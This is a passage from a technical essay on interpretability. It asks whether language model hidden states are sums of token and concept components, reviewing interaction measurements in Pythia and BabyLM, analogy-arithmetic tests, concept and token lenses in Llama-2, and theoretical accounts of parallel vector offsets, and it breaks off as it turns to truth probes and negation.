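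Experiments that move task vectors between prompts come a little closer. In a university lecture, *Linear representation hypothesis, feature superposition*, Zhong (2026) describes work from 2023 in which researchers extracted a task's vector from a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt without any, and the model then performed the task. This requires one vector to work well enough for many different words, but as with the small Markov models, that is compatible with a moderate interaction between task and word.

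Models don't always form task vectors. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) cites studies in which these vectors often failed to appear, including some where the task was to approximate a mathematical function from examples. In the small transformers, the combined representation of a task and a token can be close to a sum in the middle of the network and far from one at the end. But that evidence comes from tables of three tasks and six or eight tokens. To find out whether real words behave the same way, researchers have to vary the word and the concept together in ordinary text.

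## Words and their grammatical classes in pretrained models

Houghton and colleagues varied the word and the concept together in ordinary English text to study a question from linguistics. Some linguists, including Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg, argue that speakers store frequent words and phrases as wholes, even when they could work out their properties from the parts. On this view, someone who knows the word "walk" and knows how verbs behave may still have a separate memory of "walk" as a verb. The counterpart of this separate memory in a language model is the interaction term. Houghton and colleagues call the token component the "item effect" and the concept component the "class effect", where the classes are either noun and verb or subject and object.

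### Interactions in networks that don't need them

Houghton and colleagues first experimented with networks much simpler than a language model. Each has a single hidden layer and takes three inputs: a word (one of 60), a class (one of 4) and a context (one of 400). It learns to match known probabilities for the next token. They built these probabilities by taking a weighted sum of logits for the word, the class, the context and the combination of word and class, then applying the softmax. By changing the weights, they could make the combination matter a lot, a little or not at all. They also varied the width of the hidden layer from 8 to 256 dimensions, and trained 37,800 networks in total.

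When the combination has a weight of zero, the correct logits are an exact sum. Networks with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, still developed a small interaction. Its median share was 0.56% at the widest layer, and the split-half method detected an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

ReLU can turn a sum into an interaction, as in the earlier example of a unit that responds only to "walk" as a verb. A network without a nonlinear function can't do this, because its hidden layer is always a sum of a word part, a class part and a context part.

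The networks can predict correctly without this interaction. Their logits are a linear function of the hidden layer, so if a network matched the additive probabilities exactly, any interaction would have to lie in directions that have no effect on the logits. A network that fits imperfectly could also have a little interaction in other directions. Houghton and colleagues conclude that some of the interaction comes from the architecture rather than the language. That seems right, but the amount is tiny compared with what they found in language models. These networks also received the class as an input, whereas a language model has to infer it.

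The hidden layer doesn't directly reproduce the planted weights. Wider ReLU networks represented more of the interaction, and networks represented less of it when context dominated the predictions. A small interaction share in a hidden layer therefore doesn't imply that the language is nearly additive.

### Nouns and verbs, subjects and objects

The second experiment covers six pretrained models from two families. Pythia is a set of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on 100 million words chosen to resemble the language available to a child, with 20 passes through the text for a total of about 3 billion tokens. Each BabyLM model has a Pythia counterpart with hidden states of the same width.

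Besides the 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, Houghton and colleagues studied 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The table shows how the variation between cell means divides up in the last layer:

| Model | Noun/verb: token | Noun/verb: concept | Noun/verb: interaction | Subject/object: token | Subject/object: concept | Subject/object: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
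| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 90.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 89.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 89.4% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 82.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 83.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 82.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

(The paper's main text swaps the concept ranges for the two categories, but its tables agree with each other.)

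The interaction is larger than the concept component in every model for nouns and verbs, but the two are closer in size for subjects and objects. If the cell means were unrelated random vectors, the interaction share would be about 50% in tables of these sizes, so all six models have substantial additive structure.

Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech may be tied more closely to individual words than grammatical role is. This fits the fact that "ring" means different things as a noun and as a verb, while "dog" means the same thing as a subject and as an object.

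The interaction share in Pythia is about twice as large as in BabyLM for nouns and verbs, but barely changes with model size within either family. More training data might therefore lead to more word-specific structure. This is a guess, since there are only two families and they also differ in the kind of text they were trained on.

The interaction's share grows with depth, from below 1% at the embedding layer to 5–25% in the last layer, depending on the model and category. The small Markov-chain models showed a similar rise, and the log-odds argument offers the same explanation. Changing "play" from a noun to a verb makes "football" more likely to come next, relative to "water", while the same change to "drink" makes it less likely. No sum of a word part and a class part can produce both changes, so a model that predicts English well needs some interaction in its final layer.

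*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the last layer of next-word prediction models as encoding the upcoming token rather than the current one. The last-layer shares may therefore overstate the interaction in the middle layers, where researchers more often look for concept directions.

### How much of the shift is common to all words

The fraction of a word's noun-to-verb shift that all the words share is the concept component divided by the sum of the concept component and the interaction. This sum excludes the token component.

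Houghton and colleagues don't calculate this fraction, but their figures allow it. In Pythia 1.4B, the concept component accounts for 2.4% of the variation between individual hidden states and the interaction for 6.8%. The common part is therefore 2.4/(2.4 + 6.8), or about 26% of the average squared length of the shift. The same arithmetic gives these results for all six models:

| Model | Noun to verb, last hidden state | Noun to verb, logits | Subject to object, last hidden state |
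|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 42% | 57% | 53% |
| BabyLM 350M | 35% | 52% | 45% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 32% | 51% | 37% |
| Pythia 160M | 25% | 34% | 46% |
| Pythia 410M | 28% | 32% | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 26% | 35% | 46% |

If the 78 shifts had nothing in common, the figure would be about 1%, so these models do have a shared "verb" direction. But it describes the shift of any particular word poorly. In Pythia 1.4B, adding the average noun-to-verb shift to a word's average hidden state as a noun reduces the squared distance to its average hidden state as a verb by only 26% on average.

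If all the shifts were equally long, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the average shift, and the shifts of two different words would have one of about 0.25 with each other. Random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a test for a shared direction would succeed easily even though additivity fails.

The shared part of the shift is larger in the logits than in the hidden states, especially for BabyLM. The output weights respond more strongly to the shared direction than to the average direction of the interaction. A steering vector for "verb" might therefore affect predictions more uniformly across words than we would expect from the hidden states. But in Pythia, about two thirds of the logit shift is specific to the word.

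Without Houghton and colleagues' rescaling of the dimensions, the common part in Pythia 1.4B would be about 34% instead of 26%.

### Most of the hidden state is neither word nor class

In the last layer, the context remainder makes up 56–72% of the variation between individual hidden states. These are the figures for nouns and verbs in two of the models:

| Model | Token | Concept | Interaction | Context remainder |
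|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

In Pythia 1.4B, the sum of a word effect and a class effect explains about 21% of the variation in the hidden state, and including their interaction raises this to 28%. Even if the mean hidden state for each word-class pair were perfectly additive, most of the variation would remain unexplained. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained on dice and Markov chains, the remainder due to context was at most 7%, but those sequences contained little else worth representing.

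The token component would probably be larger if the table covered a wider range of words. It contains only words that are common as both nouns and verbs, which may be more alike than, say, "walk", "the" and a comma.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) also found that context accounts for most of the variation in hidden states, although it grouped the states differently, by the token that came next. It examined the second-to-last layer of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variation was between contexts with the same next token, and only 4–12% was between broad categories of tokens. Each token belonged to a single category, so the study couldn't measure an interaction between token and category.

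### Where the interaction points

Houghton and colleagues also found that, in the last layer, less than 1% of the token component's squared length lies along the class direction. Deleting that direction from every hidden state would therefore leave almost all the differences between words intact.

They measured how much of the interaction lies in the subspace that contains the token and concept components. The share is 11–24% for nouns and verbs and 7–18% for subjects and objects, which is 3.5 to 11 times what they would expect from random orientation. They conclude that abstract and word-specific information are represented "together rather than on separate axes". But at least three quarters of the interaction lies outside that subspace in every model.

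They also say that the components become less orthogonal as models get wider, but this is true only relative to chance. For nouns and verbs in Pythia, the overlap between token and class rises from 4.6 times the chance level in the smallest model to 11.3 times in the largest. The overlap itself hardly changes, going from 0.58% to 0.55%. The ratio rises because random directions overlap less in a wider space.

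### Reading the class without the shared direction

The third experiment tests whether the interaction contains information about the class. In the last layer of the largest model in each family, Houghton and colleagues subtracted the average noun hidden state from the average verb hidden state over all the words, and removed the resulting direction from every hidden state. They then trained a separate linear probe for each word, for example to distinguish the noun uses of "walk" from its verb uses. The token component is the same in all uses of a word, so it can't help the probe.

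The probes were still accurate on examples they had not seen in training:

| Model | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 80% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 84% |

Chance is 50%. When they shuffled the class labels within each word, accuracy fell to 50–52%, so the probes weren't succeeding merely by overfitting.

Two theorems help determine whether the probes could be using a remnant of the shared class component. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) restates the theorem that if the average vectors of the classes are equal, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves the converse, that if no linear probe beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

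Removing the difference between the overall noun and verb averages prevents a single linear probe for all the words from telling nouns from verbs. The separate probes succeed because the noun and verb averages still differ within individual words. If the removed direction is the true concept component, this remaining difference can only be interaction.

The removed direction could be wrong if words occur unequally often in the two classes. In the earlier example of a perfectly additive table with uneven counts, the concept shift is (2, 0) for both tokens, but the difference between the overall averages is (2, 3.2). Removing the direction of (2, 3.2) from the shift leaves about (1.44, −0.90), which is 85% of its original length. A probe could read the class from what remains, even though the table has no interaction.

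Houghton and colleagues balanced the classes within each word for the probes, but don't say whether they did so before estimating the direction. An error as large as the one in the example is unlikely with 78 words, because their token components point in different directions and should mostly cancel. They also found an interaction in the second experiment, which gave every cell equal weight, so that finding doesn't depend on whether they balanced the classes before estimating the direction.

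The probe's accuracy doesn't measure how large the interaction is. Accuracy can be high even when the difference between two averages is small, if the hidden states vary little in the direction of that difference. Houghton and colleagues don't report the probe's accuracy from before they removed the shared direction, so it isn't clear how much the removal lowered it.

### Could the contexts explain it?

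Pythia and BabyLM process text from left to right, so when they compute the hidden state for "walk", only the preceding text can distinguish the noun from the verb. Additivity depends on whether the model combines this context with the word or just adds the same contribution from the context to any word that appears there.

Simply copying information from the previous word could produce an apparent interaction between word and class if words differ in their typical contexts. Suppose a model adds one vector to any word that follows "to" and another to any word that follows "they". If "walk" as a verb mostly follows "to" and "play" as a verb mostly follows "they", their noun-to-verb shifts will differ. The table will then show an interaction, but a table with finer concepts, such as "verb after 'to'", would be additive.

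The shuffled labels don't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between class and context. Topics cause a similar problem. If several noun uses of "play" come from one article about theatre, a probe can learn to recognise the article from some of them and classify the rest correctly.

The best evidence against simple copying comes from predicting each hidden state from the one before it, using a map trained on other words. For nouns and verbs, the predictions account for 11% of the interaction in BabyLM 1.3B and 21% in Pythia 1.4B. The test favors the copying explanation in one respect, because it compares only the directions of the predicted and actual interactions, not their sizes. Removing the 21% in Pythia 1.4B raises the common part of the noun-to-verb shift only from 26% to about 31%.

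Houghton and colleagues also ran the decomposition on the hidden state just before each word. The interaction there was smaller relative to the whole hidden state and stayed flat across the layers, whereas at the word it grew with depth. This suggests the model builds much of the interaction after it reaches the word.

Neither test fully rules out copying from further back in the text. A wider check could measure how much of a hidden state can be reconstructed from a whole window of earlier ones, as *Priors in Time* (2025) does. Training the within-word probes on the hidden state just before the word would also help. If they were nearly as accurate there, the 94% accuracy would be weak evidence about how the model represents the word itself. Houghton and colleagues report neither check.

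Differences in meaning are another likely source of the interaction. In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 0 to 2, how similar the noun and verb meanings of 138 English words are. "Work" scored 2, "play" 0.4 and "ring" 0. These ratings correlated with the distance between each word's average noun and verb vectors in several earlier language models, most strongly in Google's BERT and its multilingual version.

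If most of the interaction comes from words like "ring", it reflects differences in meaning that any good model has to represent. If words like "work" also have a large interaction, that would be better evidence that models store regular combinations as wholes. Houghton and colleagues report only totals over all the words, so their results don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Larger models and other languages

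No one appears to have published a measurement of this interaction in a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters, or in a language other than English. Studies of larger models have instead tested whether researchers can read or manipulate grammatical properties.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. The probes identified inflection, such as plural or past tense, with over 90% accuracy at most depths in five of the languages, and with 80–90% accuracy in Turkish. The word itself became harder to identify in later layers. Li and Subramani also added average shifts between inflections to hidden states, which usually changed a probe's answer. As the earlier examples showed, accurate probes and effective shifts are both possible even when the interaction is large. Their data also don't hold the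 token fixed, since "walk" and "walked" are different tokens.

Two other studies use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of speech in such a dictionary for Llama-3-8B. They could identify a word's class from the entries in use, but each class, such as noun or verb, corresponded to a group of entries rather than a single one, and related classes shared some entries. We would expect this if the class shift varied between words, but an autoencoder might also split a single shared direction into several entries.

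In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) provide evidence that models use a shared class component. They found dictionary entries for plural nouns in Pythia-70M. Removing these entries from a plural subject such as "the men in the park" made the model continue with "is" instead of "are", and adding them to a singular subject made it continue with "are" instead of "is". Results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

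The corresponding entries for singular nouns were less effective, so Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals but not singulars. The additive decomposition can't detect this asymmetry because, with two classes, the concept components are always equal and opposite, whether the model adds a vector for one class or for both.

The closest measurements for other languages come from Li and colleagues, who used multilingual BERT to compare each word's average noun vector with its average verb vector in 25 languages. For words used mainly as nouns, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) ranged from 0.03 in Indonesian to 0.38 in German. These distances combine the shift common to all words with the part specific to each word. They also pool different forms of the same word, so some of the distance may come from differences between tokens.

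## Vector offsets between matched words and sentences

An older kind of evidence for additivity comes from pairs of words that differ in one property, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The offset of a pair is the difference between its two vectors. If every pair has the same offset, any two pairs form a parallelogram, and each word's vector is the sum of a vector for its pair and a vector for its value of the property.

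A concept shift holds the token fixed, so the offset between "king" and "queen", which are different tokens, can't be a concept shift. The columns of the table are now word pairs instead of tokens. Equal offsets across these pairs would show that one property of a word adds to its other properties, but not that the word adds to a concept implied by its context.

### How analogy tests are scored

The parallelogram model of analogy comes from cognitive science. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared it with people's judgments of how similar two relations are, and found that it captures some relations better than others.

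In machine learning, the standard test is a set of 19,544 problems that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. A typical problem is "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" A program computes debugging − debug + scream and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. The correct answer is "screaming".

Most studies also exclude the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested this rule on word vectors from a program called word2vec. With the rule, about 60% of answers were correct. Without it, at most 2% were correct, because the closest word was the third input word ("scream" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in another 5%.

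A two-dimensional example shows how the rule can produce a correct answer from unrelated offsets:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| debug | (0, 10) |
| debugging | (1, 10) |
| scream | (10, 0) |
| screaming | (10, 1) |

The offsets, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. The sum debugging − debug + scream is (11, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with "scream" and 0.995 with "screaming". Once the program excludes "scream", it returns the correct answer, "screaming", only because the vectors for "scream" and "screaming" are close together.

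If all the word vectors have the same length, and so do the two offsets, the expected word ranks above the third input word only when the offsets have a cosine similarity above 0.5. The 93% found without the rule therefore suggests that two offsets for the same relation usually have a cosine similarity below 0.5, whereas additivity requires 1. The noun-to-verb shifts of two words in Pythia 1.4B have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.25, so they would usually fail this test even though they share a real direction.

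Linzen proposed comparing the standard score with methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Picking the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70% of the plural problems and about 24% of problems overall. Reversing the offset still solved 45% of the plurals. The true offset did better than these methods in every category, so it carries information, but its advantage varied widely.

He also reversed the problems. If the offsets were equal, accuracy should be the same in both directions, but it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For common capitals it fell from 90% to 53%. The largest drop, from 69% to 17%, was for US cities and their states. The offsets between cities and their states can't all be equal, because then every city in a state would have the same vector.

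### Matched pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues' experiment doesn't use nearest neighbours, so it avoids Linzen's objection. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from a standard collection of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was the change from a common word to a rarer synonym, such as "bad" to "terrible". Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs.

Park and colleagues measured how far each pair's offset extended along the average offset of the other pairs. Matched pairs extended clearly further than 100,000 random pairs for every concept except "thing to part". Leaving the pair out of the average is important because an average that included it would automatically point partly in its direction, especially with only four or five pairs.

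This measurement covers only one component of each offset. For example, the offsets (1, 5) and (1, −5) extend equally far along the first axis, yet the angle between them is 157 degrees. The test can therefore detect a shared direction even when most of each offset is specific to the word pair.

This experiment also uses output vectors rather than hidden states, and a token's output vector is the same in every context. The results are therefore about how LLaMA-2 scores possible next words, not how it represents a word it has just read.

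The experiment could include only words that are single tokens, which rules out "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some of the remaining tokens have several uses. For instance, the French word "est" is also the first piece of "estuary". Park and colleagues say such overlaps add a lot of noise.

Matched sentences would allow a similar test on hidden states, but it is hard to write two sentences that differ in exactly one concept. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, used translated passages from books instead. They averaged the differences between LLaMA-2's final hidden states for French and Spanish versions of the same passages, then compared this average with Park and colleagues' 27 output directions.

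The average difference between the hidden states of matched passages aligned better with the French-to-Spanish word direction and similar ones than with unrelated directions. This connects hidden states to output vectors, but an average can't show whether the difference is the same for individual passages. Jiang and colleagues also used the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so two opposite directions would have counted as aligned.

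### Separating meaning from spelling

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, by Feucht, Wallace and Bau, applies the analogy test to hidden states in Llama-2-7b. Its method relies on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. Each head has its own fixed matrix that determines what information the head copies.

In earlier work, Feucht and colleagues had identified token induction heads, which copy the exact tokens of an earlier passage, and concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of words. They added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads to build a "concept lens", and did the same with the 80 strongest token induction heads to build a "token lens". Multiplying a hidden state by the concept lens extracts the information that concept induction heads would copy from it.

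They ran the model on short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state at the last token of the word, here "Athens". They multiplied each hidden state by a lens, computed Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the closest word in the task was "Beijing". Wrong answers were often one of the input words, so the test evidently didn't exclude input words.

The table shows the results for two kinds of analogy. The figures in the second row are approximate and come from the project's website.

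| Example | Raw hidden state | With a lens |
|---|---|---|
| Athens − Greece + China = Beijing | 47% | 80% (concept lens) |
| coding − code + dance = dancing | 30% | 80% (token lens) |

For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five examples. The concept lens generally worked better for relations of meaning, and the token lens for changes of spelling. Either lens could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens could turn "search" into "searches". As a control, Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of all the attention heads. This was less accurate than the better of the two lenses on every standard task except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

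Vector offsets failed for opposites because one vector cannot turn "possible" into "impossible" and also turn "impossible" into "possible". It would have to equal its own negative, so it would be zero.

These results are better evidence of parallel offsets than the usual word2vec scores, because the input words were allowed as answers. By the earlier reasoning, a correct answer suggests that the two offsets had a cosine similarity above about 0.5, but the interaction could still be substantial.

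### Is the whole hidden state a sum, or only a part?

In the capital-city task, the two factors are the country (Greece or China) and the kind of place (country or capital). "Athens" shares its spelling with neither "Greece" (the same country) nor "Beijing" (the same kind of place), so any part of the hidden state that encodes the spelling belongs mostly to the interaction term of this table. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such irrelevant information interferes with arithmetic on the raw hidden states.

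Multiplying by a lens L turns the interaction term γ into Lγ, which can be small because γ is small or because L shrinks the directions in which γ points. The concept lens has full rank, so it doesn't delete any direction. But accuracy didn't fall when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 of 4,096 directions that a lens amplifies most, so the arithmetic needs at most a sixteenth of the dimensions.

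Success with a lens therefore supports additivity only in part of the hidden state. The finding is still substantial, because Feucht and colleagues selected the heads for how they copy text, not for how well they solve analogies. They chose the best layer for each task but didn't search all possible projections for one that would produce parallelograms. The model's attention heads also read this part of the hidden state, so the additive structure is available to later computation. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the features and a dataset. For analogies in Llama-2-7b, the claim also depends on the projection.

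Even within the projection, the experiment can't show that a concept from the context adds to the token. All the words in a task follow the same phrase, so the offsets only compare token components with one another. Testing whether concept and token add would require putting the same words after several phrases and checking whether each phrase shifts all of them equally.

One result suggests that the same context might not shift the hidden states of all words equally. When Feucht and colleagues removed the phrase "You will have to pay in", analogies about currencies became much less accurate. They suggest words like "real" are hard to recognise as currencies without context. If so, the phrase presumably changes the hidden state of "real" more than that of "dinar", which would be an interaction between context and word.

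Other work suggests that models use this kind of arithmetic. A 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that late feedforward layers output a vector that, when added to the representation of "Poland", makes the model answer "Warsaw". On their website, Feucht and colleagues speculate that this may be the same vector as the offset from country to capital. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) analyses mathematically how a transformer could add a task vector to a word vector to get the answer. But it assumes that an answer's vector is the sum of a task part, a word-specific part and some noise, so it can't explain why vectors have that form.

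### Explanation from word co-occurrence

Why would offsets be parallel at all? One explanation starts from how often words occur near each other. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, make three main assumptions:

1. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female.
2. Each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near any given context word by a fixed factor, whatever the word's other attributes are.
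3. The dot product of two word vectors approximates the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict.

Suppose that being royal makes a word appear 4 times as often near "princess", and being female makes it appear twice as often. If the rate for "man" is 1, the rates for "woman", "king" and "queen" are 2, 4 and 8. Computing king − man + woman from these rates gives 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, but the rate for "queen" is 8. The base-2 logarithms of the four rates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same calculation gives 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, which is the value for "queen". The same is true for every other context word, with different factors, so the four words' vectors of logarithms form an exact parallelogram.

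Additivity depends mainly on the second assumption, which requires attributes to affect the context independently. The same condition makes log-odds additive in two factors. If being female doubled the rate for commoners but halved it for royals, the logarithms would contain an interaction term.

The model also assumes that attributes occur independently across the vocabulary and that every combination of attributes is a word, but these assumptions matter less. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise, and the arithmetic still worked very well.

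It also held in a test on Wikipedia text. For each relation, they deleted the co-occurrence counts between the two words of every matched pair, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy barely fell. In their model, this is because an attribute affects a word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, so the deleted counts are a tiny part of the evidence for that attribute.

Taking the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios also helps the arithmetic. Korchinski and colleagues showed that if the vectors approximate the ratios themselves, the additional dimensions encode products of attributes, or interaction terms, and the arithmetic stays accurate only under restrictive conditions. Vectors based on the logarithm also solved more analogies on Wikipedia.

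Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real words are more complicated. "Bank", for example, has several meanings and can be a noun or a verb. Their theory is also limited to systems that learn one vector per word, which excludes transformers. However, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that both word embeddings and transformers have geometry predicted by symmetries in co-occurrence statistics, so a similar explanation may apply to language models.

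### Explanation from softmax and gradient descent

Jiang and colleagues derive parallel offsets from the task of predicting the next token. In their model, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves sex open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". Each combination of concept values corresponds to a different token. The model learns a separate vector for every type of context and for every token, and applies a softmax to their dot products. It has no attention or feedforward layers, so the theory makes predictions only about final hidden states and output vectors.

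Their first theorem assumes that in any context that leaves sex open, the odds of the female word over the matching male word are the same for every pair, regardless of the other concepts the words express. The log of these odds is the dot product of the context vector and the offset from the male word to the female word. All male-to-female offsets therefore have the same dot product with any given context vector of this kind, so two offsets can differ only in directions perpendicular to all these context vectors.

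The offsets are thus equal, not just parallel, within the span of the context vectors. Concepts that are all independent of one another satisfy the assumption. But if male and female words are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, and so is the part of the offset that the theorem covers.

The second theorem covers contexts that determine the concept's value, and it doesn't assume independence. If the text has already established that the ruler is a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero. Finite logits can't give exactly zero, so training keeps making the offsets longer. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified problem with two fixed context vectors, one for each value of the concept. Every offset needs a large positive dot product with one context vector and a large negative one with the other. Because the problem is the same for every offset, gradient descent turns them all in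 the same direction, and their cosine similarity approaches 1.

This theorem leaves out most of real training, where many concepts affect the same vectors at once. Jiang and colleagues simulated the fuller model by generating random dependencies between three to seven concepts and training on every possible context. The average cosine similarity between offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. Concepts therefore don't have to be independent for their offsets to be nearly parallel, at least when the dependencies are moderate. The conditional probabilities in the simulations all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept came close to determining another.

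### Explanation from identifiability

Another approach asks what a model's vectors must contain if its predictions are correct. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the underlying quantities. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token. The concepts can have any number of values and can depend on one another in any way. Under several conditions, the final hidden state is approximately

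h ≈ A [log p(c₁ | text), log p(c₂ | text), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values. With sex and royalty as the only concepts, the list has four entries.

This formula allows interactions because every combination has its own entry. The entries are sums only if log p(royal, female | text) equals log p(royal | text) + log p(female | text). This requires the concepts to be independent given the text, though they can still be dependent in the language as a whole.

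Liu and colleagues obtain parallel offsets by comparing two texts that differ in only one concept and assuming that each text almost completely determines all the concepts. The difference between the two hidden states then depends only on how the log-probabilities of that concept change. This is exact only if the probabilities of the other concepts, given the value of the concept that changes, are the same for both texts. That condition reintroduces a limited form of independence.

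Even then, the offsets don't have to be equally long. Suppose one pair of texts changes the probability of "female" from 0.1 to 0.9, and another changes it from 0.01 to 0.99. The log-odds change by 4.4 and 9.2, so the second offset is about twice as long as the first. The theory therefore predicts a shared direction more readily than it predicts additivity.

Some of the other conditions are also demanding. The model must predict next tokens correctly, and the text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The approximate version of the theorem also requires the probabilities of the concepts to be nearly the same whichever of the tokens used in the proof occurs. This is in tension with the conclusion, because A is calculated from the differences between these probabilities. If the differences are very small, A may transmit little information about the concepts.

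Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. For each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, they compared the offset direction with the weights of a linear classifier for that concept. Offset directions aligned much more with the classifier for the same concept than with those for other concepts. But they trained the classifiers on the same word pairs they used to calculate the offsets, which makes some alignment likely even if the theory is wrong.

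According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), work from 2024 proved that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, whether offsets are parallel depends on the probabilities a model has learned, not on which of the equivalent models training finds. This fits the earlier observation that an invertible change of coordinates preserves parallelograms.

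Parallel offsets can arise without any of these mechanisms, for example in vectors built from products of roles and fillers, the structure discussed in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). But the three theories help explain the interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured. Equal offsets follow most directly when a concept changes the odds of other words by the same factor, whatever word it applies to. Grammatical class doesn't work that way, as the example of "play" and "drink" showed. These theories are therefore compatible with a shared "verb" direction alongside a large word-specific part.

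## Linear probes carried from one context to another

Researchers often train a linear probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. If a model represents a concept and a token as a sum, the concept shifts the representation by the same vector for every token, so a probe that has learned the shift from some tokens should also work on the rest. Failure on new tokens is evidence that the concept and the token interact, although changes in the data can also make a probe fail.

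### What should carry over

Take a probe with weights w, trained only on token x. On another token, y, the gap between its average scores for concepts A and B is

w · (θ_A − θ_B) + w · (γ_Ay − γ_By)

If the interaction is zero, only the first part remains, so the probe scores A above B by the same margin on every token, including tokens that were not in its training data.

The probe's threshold may still be wrong, because changing the token from x to y adds w · (ν_y − ν_x) to every score. In the earlier example of overlapping components, the cell means for A and B are (2, 1) and (0, 1) with x, and (0, −1) and (−2, −1) with y. A probe trained on x by subtracting B's mean from A's has weights (2, 0). It scores A at 4 and B at 0, so its threshold is 2. With y, the scores are 0 and −4. The gap is still 4, but both scores are below the threshold, so the probe assigns every case to B. Its accuracy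 on y is 50%, even though the table is exactly additive.

A fairer test uses the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random case with the concept scores higher than a random case without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

The ranking can also fail for reasons unrelated to interaction. The context remainder may vary more in the new data and make the two groups overlap. Or the probe may have learned something that only correlated with the concept in training. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, gives an example from statements about where cities are. China has so many large cities that, in a carelessly built dataset, statements containing the word "China" could be more likely to be true.

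Successful transfer is weak evidence for additivity, because a probe can transfer even when the concept shift differs between tokens. In the original four-cell example, the shift is (3, 1) for x and (1, −1) for y. A probe with weights (3, 1) gives A a higher score than B for both tokens, but the gap is 10 for x and 2 for y.

### Truth and negation

The best-studied failure of transfer involves probes that detect whether a statement is true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that this network failed on statements containing "not".

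In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied the problem with simple sentences, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and their negations. They recorded LLaMA-2's hidden state at the full stop, so the current token was always the same. Here the columns of the table are affirmative and negated statements instead of tokens.

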